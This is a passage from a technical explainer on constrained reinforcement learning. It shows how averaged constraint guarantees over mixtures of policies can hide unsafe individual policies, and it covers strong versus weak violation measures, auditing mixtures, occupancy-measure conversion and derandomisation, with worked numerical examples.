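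The difference is greatest for systems that never restart. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies rewards and constraints averaged over unlimited operation. Its method produces an "external mixture", which means the system draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it for ever. A system running the two-action mixture would have a one-in-five chance of drawing the risky policy, and would then take the risky action at every step. The constraint would hold on average across many such systems, each with its own draw.

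The guarantee still relies on an average when small steps replace the best response. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses methods that adjust the policy's action probabilities a little in each round, so the policies in individual rounds can be randomised. The paper averages the signed violations over all rounds before taking the positive part, so slack in one round can offset a breach in another.

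### What it costs to keep every policy

Getting the guaranteed behaviour requires keeping every distinct policy from the training rounds. The guarantee may hold only after a great many rounds. For the method of Le and colleagues, 16B²G² ln(m + 1)/ω² rounds are sufficient, where G is now the largest constraint cost and ω is the gap at which training stops. With B = 10, G = 1, two constraints and a gap of 0.1, this is about 176,000 rounds. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

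The results with the lowest data requirements can need even more rounds. In a task where each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that total reward can be at most 10, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives four million rounds if the best policy clears the constraint by 1 and the error in each round is 0.1. The mixture may still miss the constraint by 0.6 after those rounds. For a tolerance of 0.1, the settings Wei and colleagues choose allow up to 324 million rounds, even though two policies are enough for an optimal mixture. Both algorithms collect their data once and reuse it in every round, so the extra rounds need more computing time and possibly storage, but no extra data.

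These are worst-case figures. Le and colleagues' program estimates the gap after every round and stops as soon as it is small enough. Many rounds may also produce the same policy, which can then be stored as one copy and a count. Both worked examples need only two policies, however long they run. Miryoosefi and colleagues exploit this repetition by storing earlier policies and checking whether one is good enough under the new constraint weights before training another.

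Neural networks that have changed slightly from round to round are harder to compress in this way. The networks in that experiment have only 8,704 numbers each, so 10,000 of them take up about 350 megabytes at four bytes per number. For a network with a billion numbers at two bytes each, 10,000 versions would take up 20 terabytes, and the operator would have to load a different version whenever the draw changed.

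Training and inspection also take more computation. Chen and colleagues point out that the two methods from 2019 solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every change in the multipliers. Their own method makes only one improvement to the policy per round and needs about the same number of rounds, so it reduces the work in each round but not the number of policies. An inspector would have to test each policy separately to know how it behaves. At 1,000 episodes per policy, testing 176,000 different policies would require 176 million episodes.

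An operator could avoid using a mixture by keeping only the policy from the final round, but the averaging theorem does not apply to that policy. In the two-action example, the final policy is "always risky" if training stops after the first round of a cycle and "always idle" if it stops after any of the other four. In the three-route example, with multipliers starting at zero, the final policy breaks one of the limits no matter when training stops.

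## How can violations be counted so that they do not cancel?

A round with slack has a negative violation, which offsets breaches in other rounds if the total includes it. Replacing each negative violation with zero before adding prevents this.

### Weak and strong violation

Let πₜ be the policy in round t. For constraint i, the two totals over T rounds are:

weak violation = Σₜ (Cᵢ(πₜ) − αᵢ)

strong violation = Σₜ [Cᵢ(πₜ) − αᵢ]+

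[x]+ is the positive part of x, the larger of x and zero. The names follow *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) calls the strong version "positive cumulative constraint violation" and notes that, under this measure, very safe policies in later episodes cannot make up for large violations in early ones.

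In the two-action example, training repeats a cycle of one risky round, with a violation of +0.8, and four idle rounds, each with −0.2. Over 1,000 rounds, or 200 cycles, the weak violation is 200 × (0.8 − 4 × 0.2) = 0, and the strong violation is 200 × 0.8 = 160. After 10,000 rounds, the weak violation is still 0 and the strong violation is 1,600.

When there are several constraints, researchers usually report the largest total violation of any one constraint. In the three-route example, 1,000 rounds that alternate between left and right have a weak violation of 0 and a strong violation of 250 in each zone. The largest strong total is therefore 0.25 per round, even though every policy exceeds one of the limits by 0.5. Adding the strong totals for the two zones gives 0.5 per round.

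Shortfalls in reward can cancel too, because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best safe one. In the two-action example, the best expected reward within the limit is 0.2. An idle round falls short of this by 0.2 and a risky round exceeds it by 0.8, so the signed shortfalls also average to zero over the mixture.

Violations can cancel unless the positive part of each one is taken before summing. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) sum the signed violations first and then take the positive part, as Ding and colleagues do, which gives 0 for the two-action cycle. This suits a guarantee about the mixture but gives little information about the individual policies.

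Even the strong violation can leave out violations that cancel within a round if that round's "policy" is itself a mixture, as in the first episode of the algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. With one constraint, the known safe policy gets a weight of (d − τ)/(d − γ), where d is the highest possible cost, τ the threshold and γ the safe policy's cost. For the two-action example, this is (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0) = 0.8. If the new policy is "always risky", the mixture's expected cost is exactly the threshold of 0.2, so it adds nothing to the strong violation, although one draw in five selects a policy with a cost of 1.

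### Which algorithms limit the strong violation

Efroni and colleagues studied both measures for an agent that starts without knowing the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. The agent follows one policy per episode, so each episode is a round. Two of their four algorithms use linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear limits. With high probability, the strong violation of these two algorithms grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The other two use the Lagrangian, and their bounds also grow like √T but apply only to the weak violation.

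Linear programming suits the problem because rewards and costs are linear in the occupancy measure. Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the costs from past episodes and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so that it does not rule out the optimal policy by mistake. It then finds the policy with the best estimated reward among those whose estimated costs are within every limit. This is a single policy, randomised if necessary. Its violation has two parts:

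violation = (true cost − estimated cost) + (estimated cost − threshold)

The second part is never positive, because the algorithm keeps the estimated cost within the limit. The violation in each episode is therefore at most the estimation error. These errors shrink as data accumulates, and their sum grows only like √T.

In the two-action example, suppose the algorithm has tried the risky action n times, has correctly estimated its cost as 1, and subtracts a margin of 1/√n. After 100 tries, it treats the cost as 0.9 and takes the risky action with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222. The policy's true expected cost is then about 0.022 above the threshold of 0.2. After 10,000 tries, the excess is about 0.002. Early policies are slightly unsafe, but the algorithm never needs to alternate between policies with a cost of 0 and policies with a cost of 1.

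The Lagrangian algorithms do not enforce the limits on any single episode's policy. Their multipliers track the running total of signed violations, so keeping the multipliers small bounds only the weak violation. Efroni and colleagues believe the weaker guarantee is not an artefact of their proof, because a stronger one would require better convergence results for the underlying optimisation method. They left open whether Lagrangian algorithms could have a strong bound, and later algorithms have at least partly resolved that question.

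The question matters because linear programs become very large. For a task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the smaller of the two programs has roughly 200,000 variables and the larger has roughly 200 million. The Lagrangian algorithms avoid these programs, and most methods used in practice are based on the Lagrangian.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) tested the two Lagrangian algorithms on a randomly generated task with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. The policies kept breaking the constraint for as long as training ran, although the average error shrank. Changing the step size made the swings faster or slower, but not smaller. Versions modified to damp the swings did worse than the originals on the weak measure and better on the strong one. The researchers deliberately made reward and constraint conflict,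 because the swings do not arise when the constraint is easy to satisfy. The experiment therefore shows that cancellation can happen outside worked examples, but not how common it is.

### What a strong bound guarantees

Suppose that the strong violation of a constraint over T rounds is at most M√T, where M is a fixed number. Let N be the number of rounds whose policy exceeds the threshold by at least ε. Each of these rounds adds at least ε to the strong violation, and no other round can subtract anything, so

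Nε ≤ M√T, and therefore N/T ≤ M/(ε√T)

The share of rounds that are unsafe by at least ε tends to zero as training continues. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound on this share is a trivial 100% after 10,000 rounds, 10% after a million, and 1% after 100 million.

A bound on the weak violation does not imply this. Müller and colleagues note that a learner alternating between safe and unsafe policies can have a weak violation of zero while being unsafe in every second episode.

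If each of m constraints has the same upper bound on the share of rounds that break it by ε, then the share of rounds that break at least one of them by ε is at most m times that bound.

The faster the strong bound grows, the more slowly the share shrinks. If the bound grows like √T, halving the share takes four times as many rounds. One algorithm by Müller and colleagues has a bound that grows like T^0.93, so the share shrinks only like T^−0.07, and halving it takes about 20,000 times as many rounds.

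Even with a √T bound, unsafe rounds can keep occurring. In the numerical example, up to 100,000 of the first million rounds may be unsafe by at least 0.1, and up to a million of the first 100 million. The bound allows these to be any of the rounds, including the last. But if an engineer picks a round uniformly at random and keeps its policy, the probability that the policy is unsafe by at least ε is exactly N/T.

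As with strict feasibility, a designer can remove the tolerance by training against a threshold that is lower by ε. A policy that breaks the real limit then exceeds the training limit by more than ε, so the same bound applies. Müller and colleagues suggest using a smaller ε when more rounds are planned. With ε = T^(−1/4), the share of rounds that break the real limit is at most M/T^(1/4). For M = 10 and 100 million rounds, the threshold is lowered by 0.01 and up to 10% of rounds may be unsafe. This method requires that some policies meet the lower threshold, and the extra caution may reduce the reward.

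No algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode of an unknown task without further assumptions. Müller and colleagues explain that the agent cannot know an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by assuming that the designer already has a policy that stays strictly below every threshold.

### When averaging is acceptable

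As with the coin toss between left and right, the mixture's average describes a system that draws a new policy for every episode, not one that draws a policy once and keeps it.

The two-action mixture draws "always risky" with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 episodes, its expected total cost is 200 whether it draws a policy once or draws a new one for each episode. With a new draw for each episode, the standard deviation of the total is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13, so the total is between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time. With a single draw, the total is 1,000 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and the standard deviation is 400.

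If the designer wants to limit total energy use over the 1,000 episodes, redrawing the policy for each episode makes sense, because energy saved in one episode is available in another. If 200 is a hard limit, though, the redrawn mixture exceeds it nearly half the time. Lowering the probability of "always risky" to 0.18 reduces the expected total to 180 and keeps the actual total within 200 about 95% of the time.

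For many operational targets, a small surplus in one period can reasonably make up for a small shortage in another. The warehouse system of Sengupta and colleagues, for example, has such targets for the share of larger containers on the floor and for the ratio of containers being emptied to containers being filled. Requiring every policy to meet such a target could rule out useful combinations of policies for little benefit.

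Some harms do not average out. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives two examples. In power grids, repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm, and giving the next patient too little does not help one who has already had too much. In both cases, the harm begins or rises sharply at the threshold, and staying well below it at other times does not undo the damage.

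The irreversibility of a harm does not by itself make the average misleading. Suppose each unit of cost is one collision. The redrawn two-action mixture and a single policy that takes the risk with probability 0.2 each time both cause an expected 200 collisions in 1,000 episodes. The average gives the correct expected number in both cases. If 200 is too many, the designer needs a lower threshold, and counting violations differently won't help.

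The strong violation does not measure individual accidents either, because each Cᵢ(π) is still an average over chance events. It is zero for that single randomised policy, even though one episode in five has a cost of 1. For anaesthesia, a strong bound on expected costs would limit how often the system uses a policy that is too dangerous on average, but protecting each patient would also require a chance constraint or a limit that holds with probability one.

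It also matters who is harmed. If 1,000 owners each receive a robot that has drawn its policy once, the fleet's average harm is almost the same as that of one robot that redraws its policy 1,000 times. A regulator may need only this average for a pollutant that mixes in the air. The average is not enough for injuries in the home, because about 200 households have a robot that always takes the risk, and they are not protected by the other 800 robots being safe.

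### Auditing a mixture

An auditor could test a mixture by running many episodes, letting the system redraw its policy each time, and averaging the costs. For the two-action mixture, 10,000 episodes give an average close to 0.2, with a standard error of 0.004. This is a valid test of the redrawn mixture, but a single policy with a cost of 0.2 would give the same average. When an episode consists of one decision, the auditor cannot tell the two apart even from the full list of costs, unless they recorded which policy the system drew in each episode.

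*Safe to Stop?* allows pooling for its diagnostic agents if the designers fix the weights and the method of drawing before the test. The whole randomised system then counts as one policy, and a statistical test can assess its error rate and coverage. The result applies only while the system continues to redraw in the same way. If an operator keeps using just one of the stopping rules, the result no longer applies, because that rule has not been tested on its own.

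Pooled error rates can also hide a poor rule that decides few cases. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two stopping rules. One decides 90% of cases and gets 2% of those wrong, and the other decides 30% and gets 14% of those wrong. The pooled error rate is (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.14)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 5%, because the better rule contributes three times as many decisions. An optimal mixture in that paper needs at most three rules, so testing each one separately would be practical.

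A policy-by-policy audit estimates each policy's expected costs by running enough episodes with it, then compares every cost with its threshold. The table gives the results this audit would produce for three mixtures that all pass a pooled audit exactly. The ten-policy mixture is the earlier example, in which each policy has a cost of 1 on a different constraint and every threshold is 0.1.

| Measure | Two-action mixture | Left–right mixture | Ten-policy mixture |
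|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled violation of each constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average positive part for each constraint | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Probability of drawing a policy that breaks a limit | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest violation by any policy | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The average positive part equals the strong violation per round if the mixture consists of the policies from training. Reported alone, it makes the ten-policy mixture look the safest of the three, although every policy in that mixture uses ten times its allowance on one constraint. An audit should therefore also report the probability of drawing a policy that violates a constraint and how large the violation can be.

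The auditor must average each policy's episodes before taking the positive part, and take the positive part before averaging over policies. Taking the positive part of each episode separately would give the single randomised policy an average of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as the two-action mixture. Sampling error can also produce apparent violations. A policy exactly at the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.4 per episode, shows an average excess of about 0.016 in tests of 100 episodes, because the positive part discards the errors in its favour.

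Testing every policy from a long training run may be impractical, but an auditor can test a random sample drawn with the mixture's own weights. If unsafe policies made up at least 5% of the mixture by weight, the probability that 59 independent draws would all be safe would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. An auditor who finds 59 safe policies in 59 draws can say with 95% confidence that unsafe policies make up less than 5% of the mixture by weight, provided that the test of each policy is accurate. At 400 episodes per policy, this takes 23,600 episodes, however many policies the mixture contains.

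## Can the mixture be turned into one policy with the same costs?

An operator who doesn't want to store and test thousands of policies could try to merge them into one. If the problem is small enough to list every state, the operator can do this exactly by using the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy is expected to visit each state and take each action there.

### The exact conversion

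Let the mixture draw policy πⱼ with probability wⱼ. Start by averaging the members' occupancy measures:

q̄(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ q(s, a; πⱼ)

Then, in each state, choose each action in proportion to its averaged visits:

π̄(a | s) = q̄(s, a) / Σ_b q̄(s, b)

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. If no member ever visits s, the formula gives zero divided by zero, but the new policy can use any action probabilities there because it never reaches s either.

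In the earlier corridor example, a bold policy enters the corridor and speeds, while a cautious policy waits outside but would stop if it were inside. Only the bold policy reaches the corridor, so all the visits being averaged end in speeding. The converted policy therefore enters half the time and always speeds once inside. Its expected cost is 0.5, the same as the mixture's.

We can prove that the costs always match by treating the step number as part of the state, so that "in the corridor at step 2" is its own state. The agent then visits each state at most once per episode, so q̄(s, a) is the probability that it visits s and takes action a there.

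1. At the first step, the mixture and π̄ are in each state with the same probability, because the policy has no influence on where an episode starts.
2. Suppose that they are in each state with the same probability at step h. In state s, π̄ takes action a with probability q̄(s, a) / Σ_b q̄(s, b). The probability that it is in s and takes a is therefore q̄(s, a), as under the mixture.
3. The next state depends only on the current state and action. These have the same probabilities in both cases, so the state at step h + 1 does too.

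The two occupancy measures therefore agree at every step. The expected reward and each expected cost are weighted sums of q̄(s, a) with fixed weights, so the conversion doesn't change them, however many constraints there are.

For discounted tasks without a fixed end, Denardo and colleagues give a balance equation for each state, in which the visits to that state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states and actions. These equations are linear, so the average of several occupancy measures also satisfies them.

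### Why the visits matter

Suppose that an agent chooses between actions a and b twice, and a mismatch between its two choices costs 1. The state at the second step records the first choice. One policy always plays a and the other always plays b. The table shows what happens when an operator combines them in equal parts:

| Policy | Chance of a at step 1 | Chance of a after a | Chance of a after b | Expected cost |
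|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of action probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of visits | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the action probabilities gives "always b" half the weight in a state it never reaches. With a cost threshold of 0.2, the averaging would turn two safe policies into an unsafe one. With ten actions and ten such policies, the expected cost would be 0.9. The exact conversion produces a policy whose cost is the average of the members' costs, so if every member meets a limit, the converted policy meets it too.

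The conversion requires the state to contain everything relevant. If the agent could not see its first choice at the second step, both methods would give an expected cost of 0.5. The mixture would still have zero cost, because an agent that follows one policy throughout the episode does not need to remember its first choice.

A designer can still average the policies' action probabilities, as long as they evaluate the resulting policy rather than assume that its performance is the average of the originals'. Li and colleagues interpolate in this way between a reliable baseline policy and a more ambitious one. Before using the result, their algorithm checks that a pessimistic estimate of its reward stays above the required minimum.

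Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* as an objection to the methods of Miryoosefi and colleagues and of Le and colleagues. They accept that training can bring the distribution over policies to the optimum, but point out that the policy with averaged action probabilities may not reach it. This is because the expected total is neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities, so the total for an averaged policy can be higher or lower than the average of the members' totals. It is higher in the two-choice example (0.5 against an average of 0) and lower in the corridor (0.25 against 0.5).

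They conclude that this invalidates the results of both 2019 papers. That seems too strong, at least for Le and colleagues, who extend their set of policies to include mixtures. The equation that Kitamura and colleagues reject does fail in general, even for a mixture. It replaces the average of each round's multiplier times that round's violation with the product of the two averages. But the earlier proof that the averaged strategies are near-minimax doesn't need this equation. It averages the policies against fixed multipliers and the multipliers against a fixed mixture, and linearity is enough for both steps. The objection does apply to anyone who implements the result by averaging action probabilities. (An erratum withdraws the main result of Kitamura and colleagues, which concerns an algorithm of their own, but the error does not affect their argument about mixing.)

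Their experiments ran one Lagrangian method on randomly generated problems with seven states, four actions and five constraints, then averaged its policies in two ways, by occupancy measure and by action probability. Only averaging the occupancy measures produced a policy close to the optimum.

Kitamura and colleagues also note that averaging occupancy measures is well defined only for a single environment, because the visits depend on how the environment responds. This matters if the surroundings change after the conversion. Suppose a new obstacle pushes a robot into a part of the hall that no policy in the mixture used to visit. Each policy might have stopped safely there, but the conversion doesn't preserve that behaviour, so the converted policy's action there is arbitrary and could be dangerous.

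### The breach moves from the policy to the episode

In the three-route example, the left and right policies each account for half of the visits to the starting point, and each then visits a different zone. The conversion therefore produces a single policy that goes left or right with equal probability. This policy has an expected reward of 1 and spends an average of half a minute in each zone, so it meets both limits exactly.

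An audit of each policy would have failed both members of the mixture before the conversion, but it would pass the single policy that replaces them. The robot still spends a full minute in one of the two zones in every episode, just as it did when it drew a policy each time, so each episode exceeds the limit for one zone.

The conversion helps an operator who would otherwise draw a policy once and keep it. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, every household would have a robot with an expected cost of 0.2 per episode. The total expected harm would be the same, but it would be spread across all the households instead of concentrated in a fifth of them.

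The conversion is guaranteed to preserve only expected totals. In the earlier example with ten decisions per episode, the mixture selects "always risky" with probability 0.2. If the state contains only the step number, the converted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.2 at each decision. The expected cost is 2 in both cases, but the share of episodes with at least one risky action rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The converted policy would therefore violate a chance constraint that allows risky actions in at most a quarter of episodes, even though the mixture satisfies it.

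The designer can prevent this by adding to the state a record of whether the agent has already taken a risk in this episode. Only "always risky" reaches states where a risk has been recorded, so the converted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.2 at the first decision and then repeats its choice. This restores both the mixture's 20% and its episodes that cost 10.

### Splitting one policy back into a mixture

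Denardo and colleagues show how to reverse the conversion by splitting a randomised policy into deterministic policies with the same average occupancy measure. Splitting a suitable optimal policy for a problem with K constraints gives the mixture of at most K + 1 policies described earlier, a result they credit to Feinberg and Shwartz (1996). If each policy must differ from the next in only one state, some may have probability zero.

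The number K + 1 comes from counting the actions used in an optimal solution. The search for the best occupancy measure is a linear program with one balance equation per state and K limits. Such a program has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than equations and limits combined, so with N states, at most N + K state–action pairs have positive entries. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one action, which leaves at most K extra actions in total. Splitting removes these one at a time and so produces at most K + 1 deterministic policies.

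When a randomised policy is split into a mixture of deterministic policies, the mixture weights generally differ from the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot at a door waits or leaves with equal probability. Leaving ends the episode. Each wait has a 50% chance of draining the battery, which also ends the episode, and otherwise returns the robot to the same choice. The expected number of visits to the door, v, satisfies v = 1 + ¼v, so v = 4/3, and the robot makes on average 2/3 of a wait and 2/3 of a departure per episode. A robot that always waits makes 2 waits on average, and one that always leaves makes 1 departure, so the mixture that matches these averages puts weight 1/3 on always waiting and 2/3 on always leaving.

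The weight of "always wait" is the randomised policy's expected number of waits divided by the average number of times a robot that always waits is at the door. That robot is there twice on average, so the weight is (2/3)/2 = 1/3. A robot that always leaves is there once, so the weight of "always leave" is (2/3)/1 = 2/3. This mixture produces 2/3 of a wait and 2/3 of a departure on average, so converting it back into one policy makes waiting and leaving equally likely again.

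In the three-route example, the single policy that the conversion produced is equivalent to choosing at random between the left and right policies, each of which breaks a limit. A randomised policy can therefore meet every limit in expectation and still be equivalent to a random draw among deterministic policies that each break one.

### Combining a few trusted policies

A designer may already have a few trusted policies, perhaps written by experts, and want to combine them. If the agent draws one for the whole episode, finding the best weights is a linear program with one variable per policy. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding the best weights is NP-hard if the agent instead redraws at every step, using the same weights in every state. No known algorithm solves all NP-hard problems of this kind efficiently,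 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the restriction to a given set of policies, since the best of all policies for the same task can be found efficiently.

In the two-choice example, let w be the weight on "always a". If the agent draws one policy and keeps it, the cost is 0 for every w. If it draws afresh at each step, its choices mismatch with probability 2w(1 − w), which is zero when w is 0 or 1 and highest when w is 1/2. The weights are multiplied because the agent draws twice. With many policies, the cost can contain a product for each pair. Banijamali and colleagues choose these products to represent a network, so that the lowest possible cost gives the size of the largest group of nodes with no links between them. Finding that size is a well-known hard problem, so finding the lowest cost is hard too.

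A proposed alternative is to search over weighted sums of the policies' occupancy measures, then convert the result into a policy by the same division as in the exact conversion. The proposal also allows negative weights, which give a wider choice of policies but break the rule that costs average exactly. The approach works well if the original policies visit similar states.

The search has few useful combinations to choose from when the policies visit different states. Banijamali and colleagues give the example of a queue with one policy that serves slowly and another that serves quickly. Slow service leads to long queues and fast service to short ones, so the combined policy tends to serve slowly when the queue is long and quickly when it is short. It therefore behaves much like one of the two originals rather than a useful compromise between them. Combining the left and right routes has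 the same limitation, since no weighting of them produces the middle route.

### What blocks the conversion for neural networks

The exact conversion needs a table of visits to every state. A robot that steers by camera may never see the same image twice, so it cannot fill in that table. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also points out that the average is over policies, not over the networks' parameters, and that finding one network to represent the averaged policy is itself a hard problem.

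An engineer could approximate the conversion by imitation, which means running the mixture for many episodes, recording each state and action, and training a new network to predict the action from the state. As the data grows, the share of recorded visits to state s in which the mixture took action a approaches π̄(a | s), so a sufficiently flexible network would approach the converted policy.

Small errors can add up, however. Suppose that at each step the new network has a probability of at most ε of acting differently from the converted policy. The probability that the two have differed at least once by step h is then at most hε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, their expected total costs over H steps can differ by up to ε(1 + 2 + … + H). For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, this is about 5, which could exceed the whole allowance. The engineer would therefore have to test the new network's costs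 directly.

The counting argument also gives a way to shrink the collection without merging any networks. Given estimates of each stored policy's reward and K costs, a linear program can find the weights that give the highest average reward within the limits. Because the program has K limits and the weights must add up to 1, some optimal solution uses at most K + 1 policies. If the original mixture met the limits, the smaller one earns at least as much reward, up to errors in the estimates. This saves storage and makes testing easier, but the agent still has to draw a policy, and every remaining policy may be unsafe.

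### Putting the multiplier into the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes one network that still switches between behaviours. The network receives the current multipliers along with the ordinary state and learns to approximate a best response to every setting of the multipliers. The program continues to adjust the multipliers after training. At regular intervals, it compares what the agent has done with the requirements and updates the multipliers by the usual rule.

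In the two-action example, a system with a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.99 would repeat the five-round cycle during use. It would take the risk in exactly 200 of 1,000 episodes, whereas the count for a redrawn mixture has a standard deviation of about 13. The multiplier records how far the agent has exceeded its allowance.

The paper's theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with some margin, that the quantities are bounded, and that the program's measurements are right on average. Under these assumptions, each system's own long-run average of every constrained quantity meets its limit with probability one. This is a stronger guarantee than the one for a system that draws one policy and keeps it for ever. The expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between the quantity in one step and its limit.

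However, the theorem doesn't limit violations over a short period. The paper's algorithm starts with multipliers of zero, so the two-action agent takes the risk in each of its first 13 episodes. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound on lost reward from 0.032 to 0.0032, but increases the initial run of risky episodes to about 125. In the three-route example, the robot alternates between left and right and never takes the middle route, so every episode still breaks a limit.

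The operator also cannot stop updating the multipliers and keep the current behaviour. In the paper's simulation of the monitoring task, the agent switches between always leaving the first region at the next step and always staying there. Neither behaviour alone meets the requirements, although their average over time does. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The method suits tasks like these, where the aim is to divide time between places and a late visit can make up for an absence.

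A different version of state augmentation can rule out violations in individual episodes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that tracks the remaining allowance in the state and sets the reward to minus infinity if the agent exceeds the allowance. With an allowance of half a minute per zone in each episode, neither the left nor the right route would be acceptable, so the robot would have to take the middle route and give up 0.2 of reward. The 2026 paper uses a bounded adjustment to the reward instead, which helps bound the total violation over a long run but is not meant to prevent every breach.

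### Replacing randomised classifiers with deterministic ones

Researchers who train classifiers under fairness constraints face a simpler version of the same problem, because their methods often return a randomised classifier. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomised one.

A mixture of classifiers is easy to merge into one. A classifier that makes one decision per person does not affect who appears, so every member of the mixture is applied to the same people, and averaging the members' decision probabilities gives a single classifier with exactly the same costs. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) gives the example of a mixture that uses a cutoff of 0.2 with probability 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.4 with probability 0.7. The equivalent single rule rejects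 everyone who scores below 0.2, accepts everyone above 0.4, and accepts people in between with probability 0.3.

Rounding each probability to the more likely decision would remove the randomness, but it would reject everyone between the cutoffs, which could break a constraint on the overall acceptance rate. Cotter and colleagues also consider hashing, in which a fixed formula turns each person's data into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The classifier accepts people between the cutoffs if their number is below 0.3. It always makes the same decision for the same data, and it still accepts about 30% of the people between the cutoffs if that group is large and varied.

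Hashing needs variety in the data. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* explains that Cotter and colleagues prove a limit on the quality of the approximation, which depends on how much probability is concentrated on single points. The two-action example is the extreme case. The agent always faces the same state, so any deterministic policy has a cost of 0 or 1, and none comes close to 0.2. A delivery robot could use the order number to vary its route, going left for odd numbers and right for even ones. This deterministic policy would meet both limits on average over the orders, but each delivery would still take the robot through a danger zone for a full minute.

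Deterministic rules of this kind also treat similar cases differently. According to *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022), Cotter and colleagues observe that their construction typically gives similar people very different predictions. The paper looks for methods that preserve both the overall results and the similar treatment of similar people, partly because people may alter their data to get the decision they want. For a safety constraint, hashing would also fix which situations receive the risky action. Someone whose home always presents the same situation could face that action every time, whereas a randomised policy would take it only occasionally.

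*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) obtains a deterministic classifier by fixing the multipliers at their training average and computing a final best response. The paper acknowledges that this may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the fairness constraints. The same step gives poor results in both worked examples. In the two-action cycle, the average multiplier is 1.03 and the best response is "always idle", which is safe but earns no reward. In the three-route example, both average multipliers are 0.025, so the left and right routes are each worth 1 and the middle route 0.825. The final policy goes left or right and spends twice the allowed time in one zone. The violation is more likely to be mild when a classifier decides many different cases and few are close to a tie, but in these examples a tie decides every episode.

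## Can one acceptable policy be picked out of the mixture?

An operator who cannot merge the stored policies may still be able to keep one and discard the rest. Le and colleagues suggested this in 2019. Their program already estimates the reward and costs of each round's policy, so an engineer can use those estimates to choose the best one. They did not prove that the chosen policy would meet the constraints. Sengupta and colleagues change how training penalises violations, give a rule for choosing one policy, and prove a bound on how far that policy can fall short. In the three-route example, however, the bound still allows a policy that spends twice the permitted time in one danger zone.

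### A score that gives no credit for slack

The usual Lagrangian rewards a policy for leaving part of its allowance unused, so slack in one zone can pay for excess in the other. Sengupta and colleagues remove this credit. For a policy or mixture D, let X(D) be its worst excess, which is the largest of its violations, or zero if none is positive. A single multiplier λ replaces the separate ones:

score(D, λ) = R(D) − λ X(D)

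At λ = 1, the left and right routes each score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the middle route scores 0.8. The even mixture of left and right scores 1, because its expected time in each zone equals the limit.

Training is again a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. After T rounds, the program runs each round's policy for a fixed number of episodes and averages that policy's rewards and costs. It uses these averages to estimate each policy's score at the average multiplier λ̄, then returns the policy with the highest estimate.

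The change leaves the original requirement in place, because the formula averages the costs over the policies before taking the positive part. X(D) is therefore zero exactly when the mixture's average costs are all within their limits. Every mixture that was feasible before is still feasible, and the even mixture of left and right is still optimal. The change was meant to ensure that most policies are nearly safe, since a positive part is never negative and its average can be close to zero only if most of the individual values are. That reasoning would apply if the formula took the positive part for each policy and then averaged.

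### The Frank–Wolfe learner

The new score makes the learner's task harder. The usual Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, so the learner can maximise it by solving one ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The new score has kinks, because the penalty starts only when a limit is broken and a different constraint can become the worst one. Sengupta and colleagues therefore use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation. Within each round of training, the learner makes several passes:

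1. Find the constraint with the largest violation at the current occupancy measure.
2. If that violation is positive, subtract λ times that constraint's cost from the reward at every step. Otherwise, leave the reward unchanged.
3. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on the adjusted reward.
4. Stop if the new agent's total adjusted reward exceeds the current one by no more than a set tolerance.
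5. Otherwise, move the current occupancy measure a fraction 2/(w + 1) of the way towards the new agent's, where w is the number of the pass.

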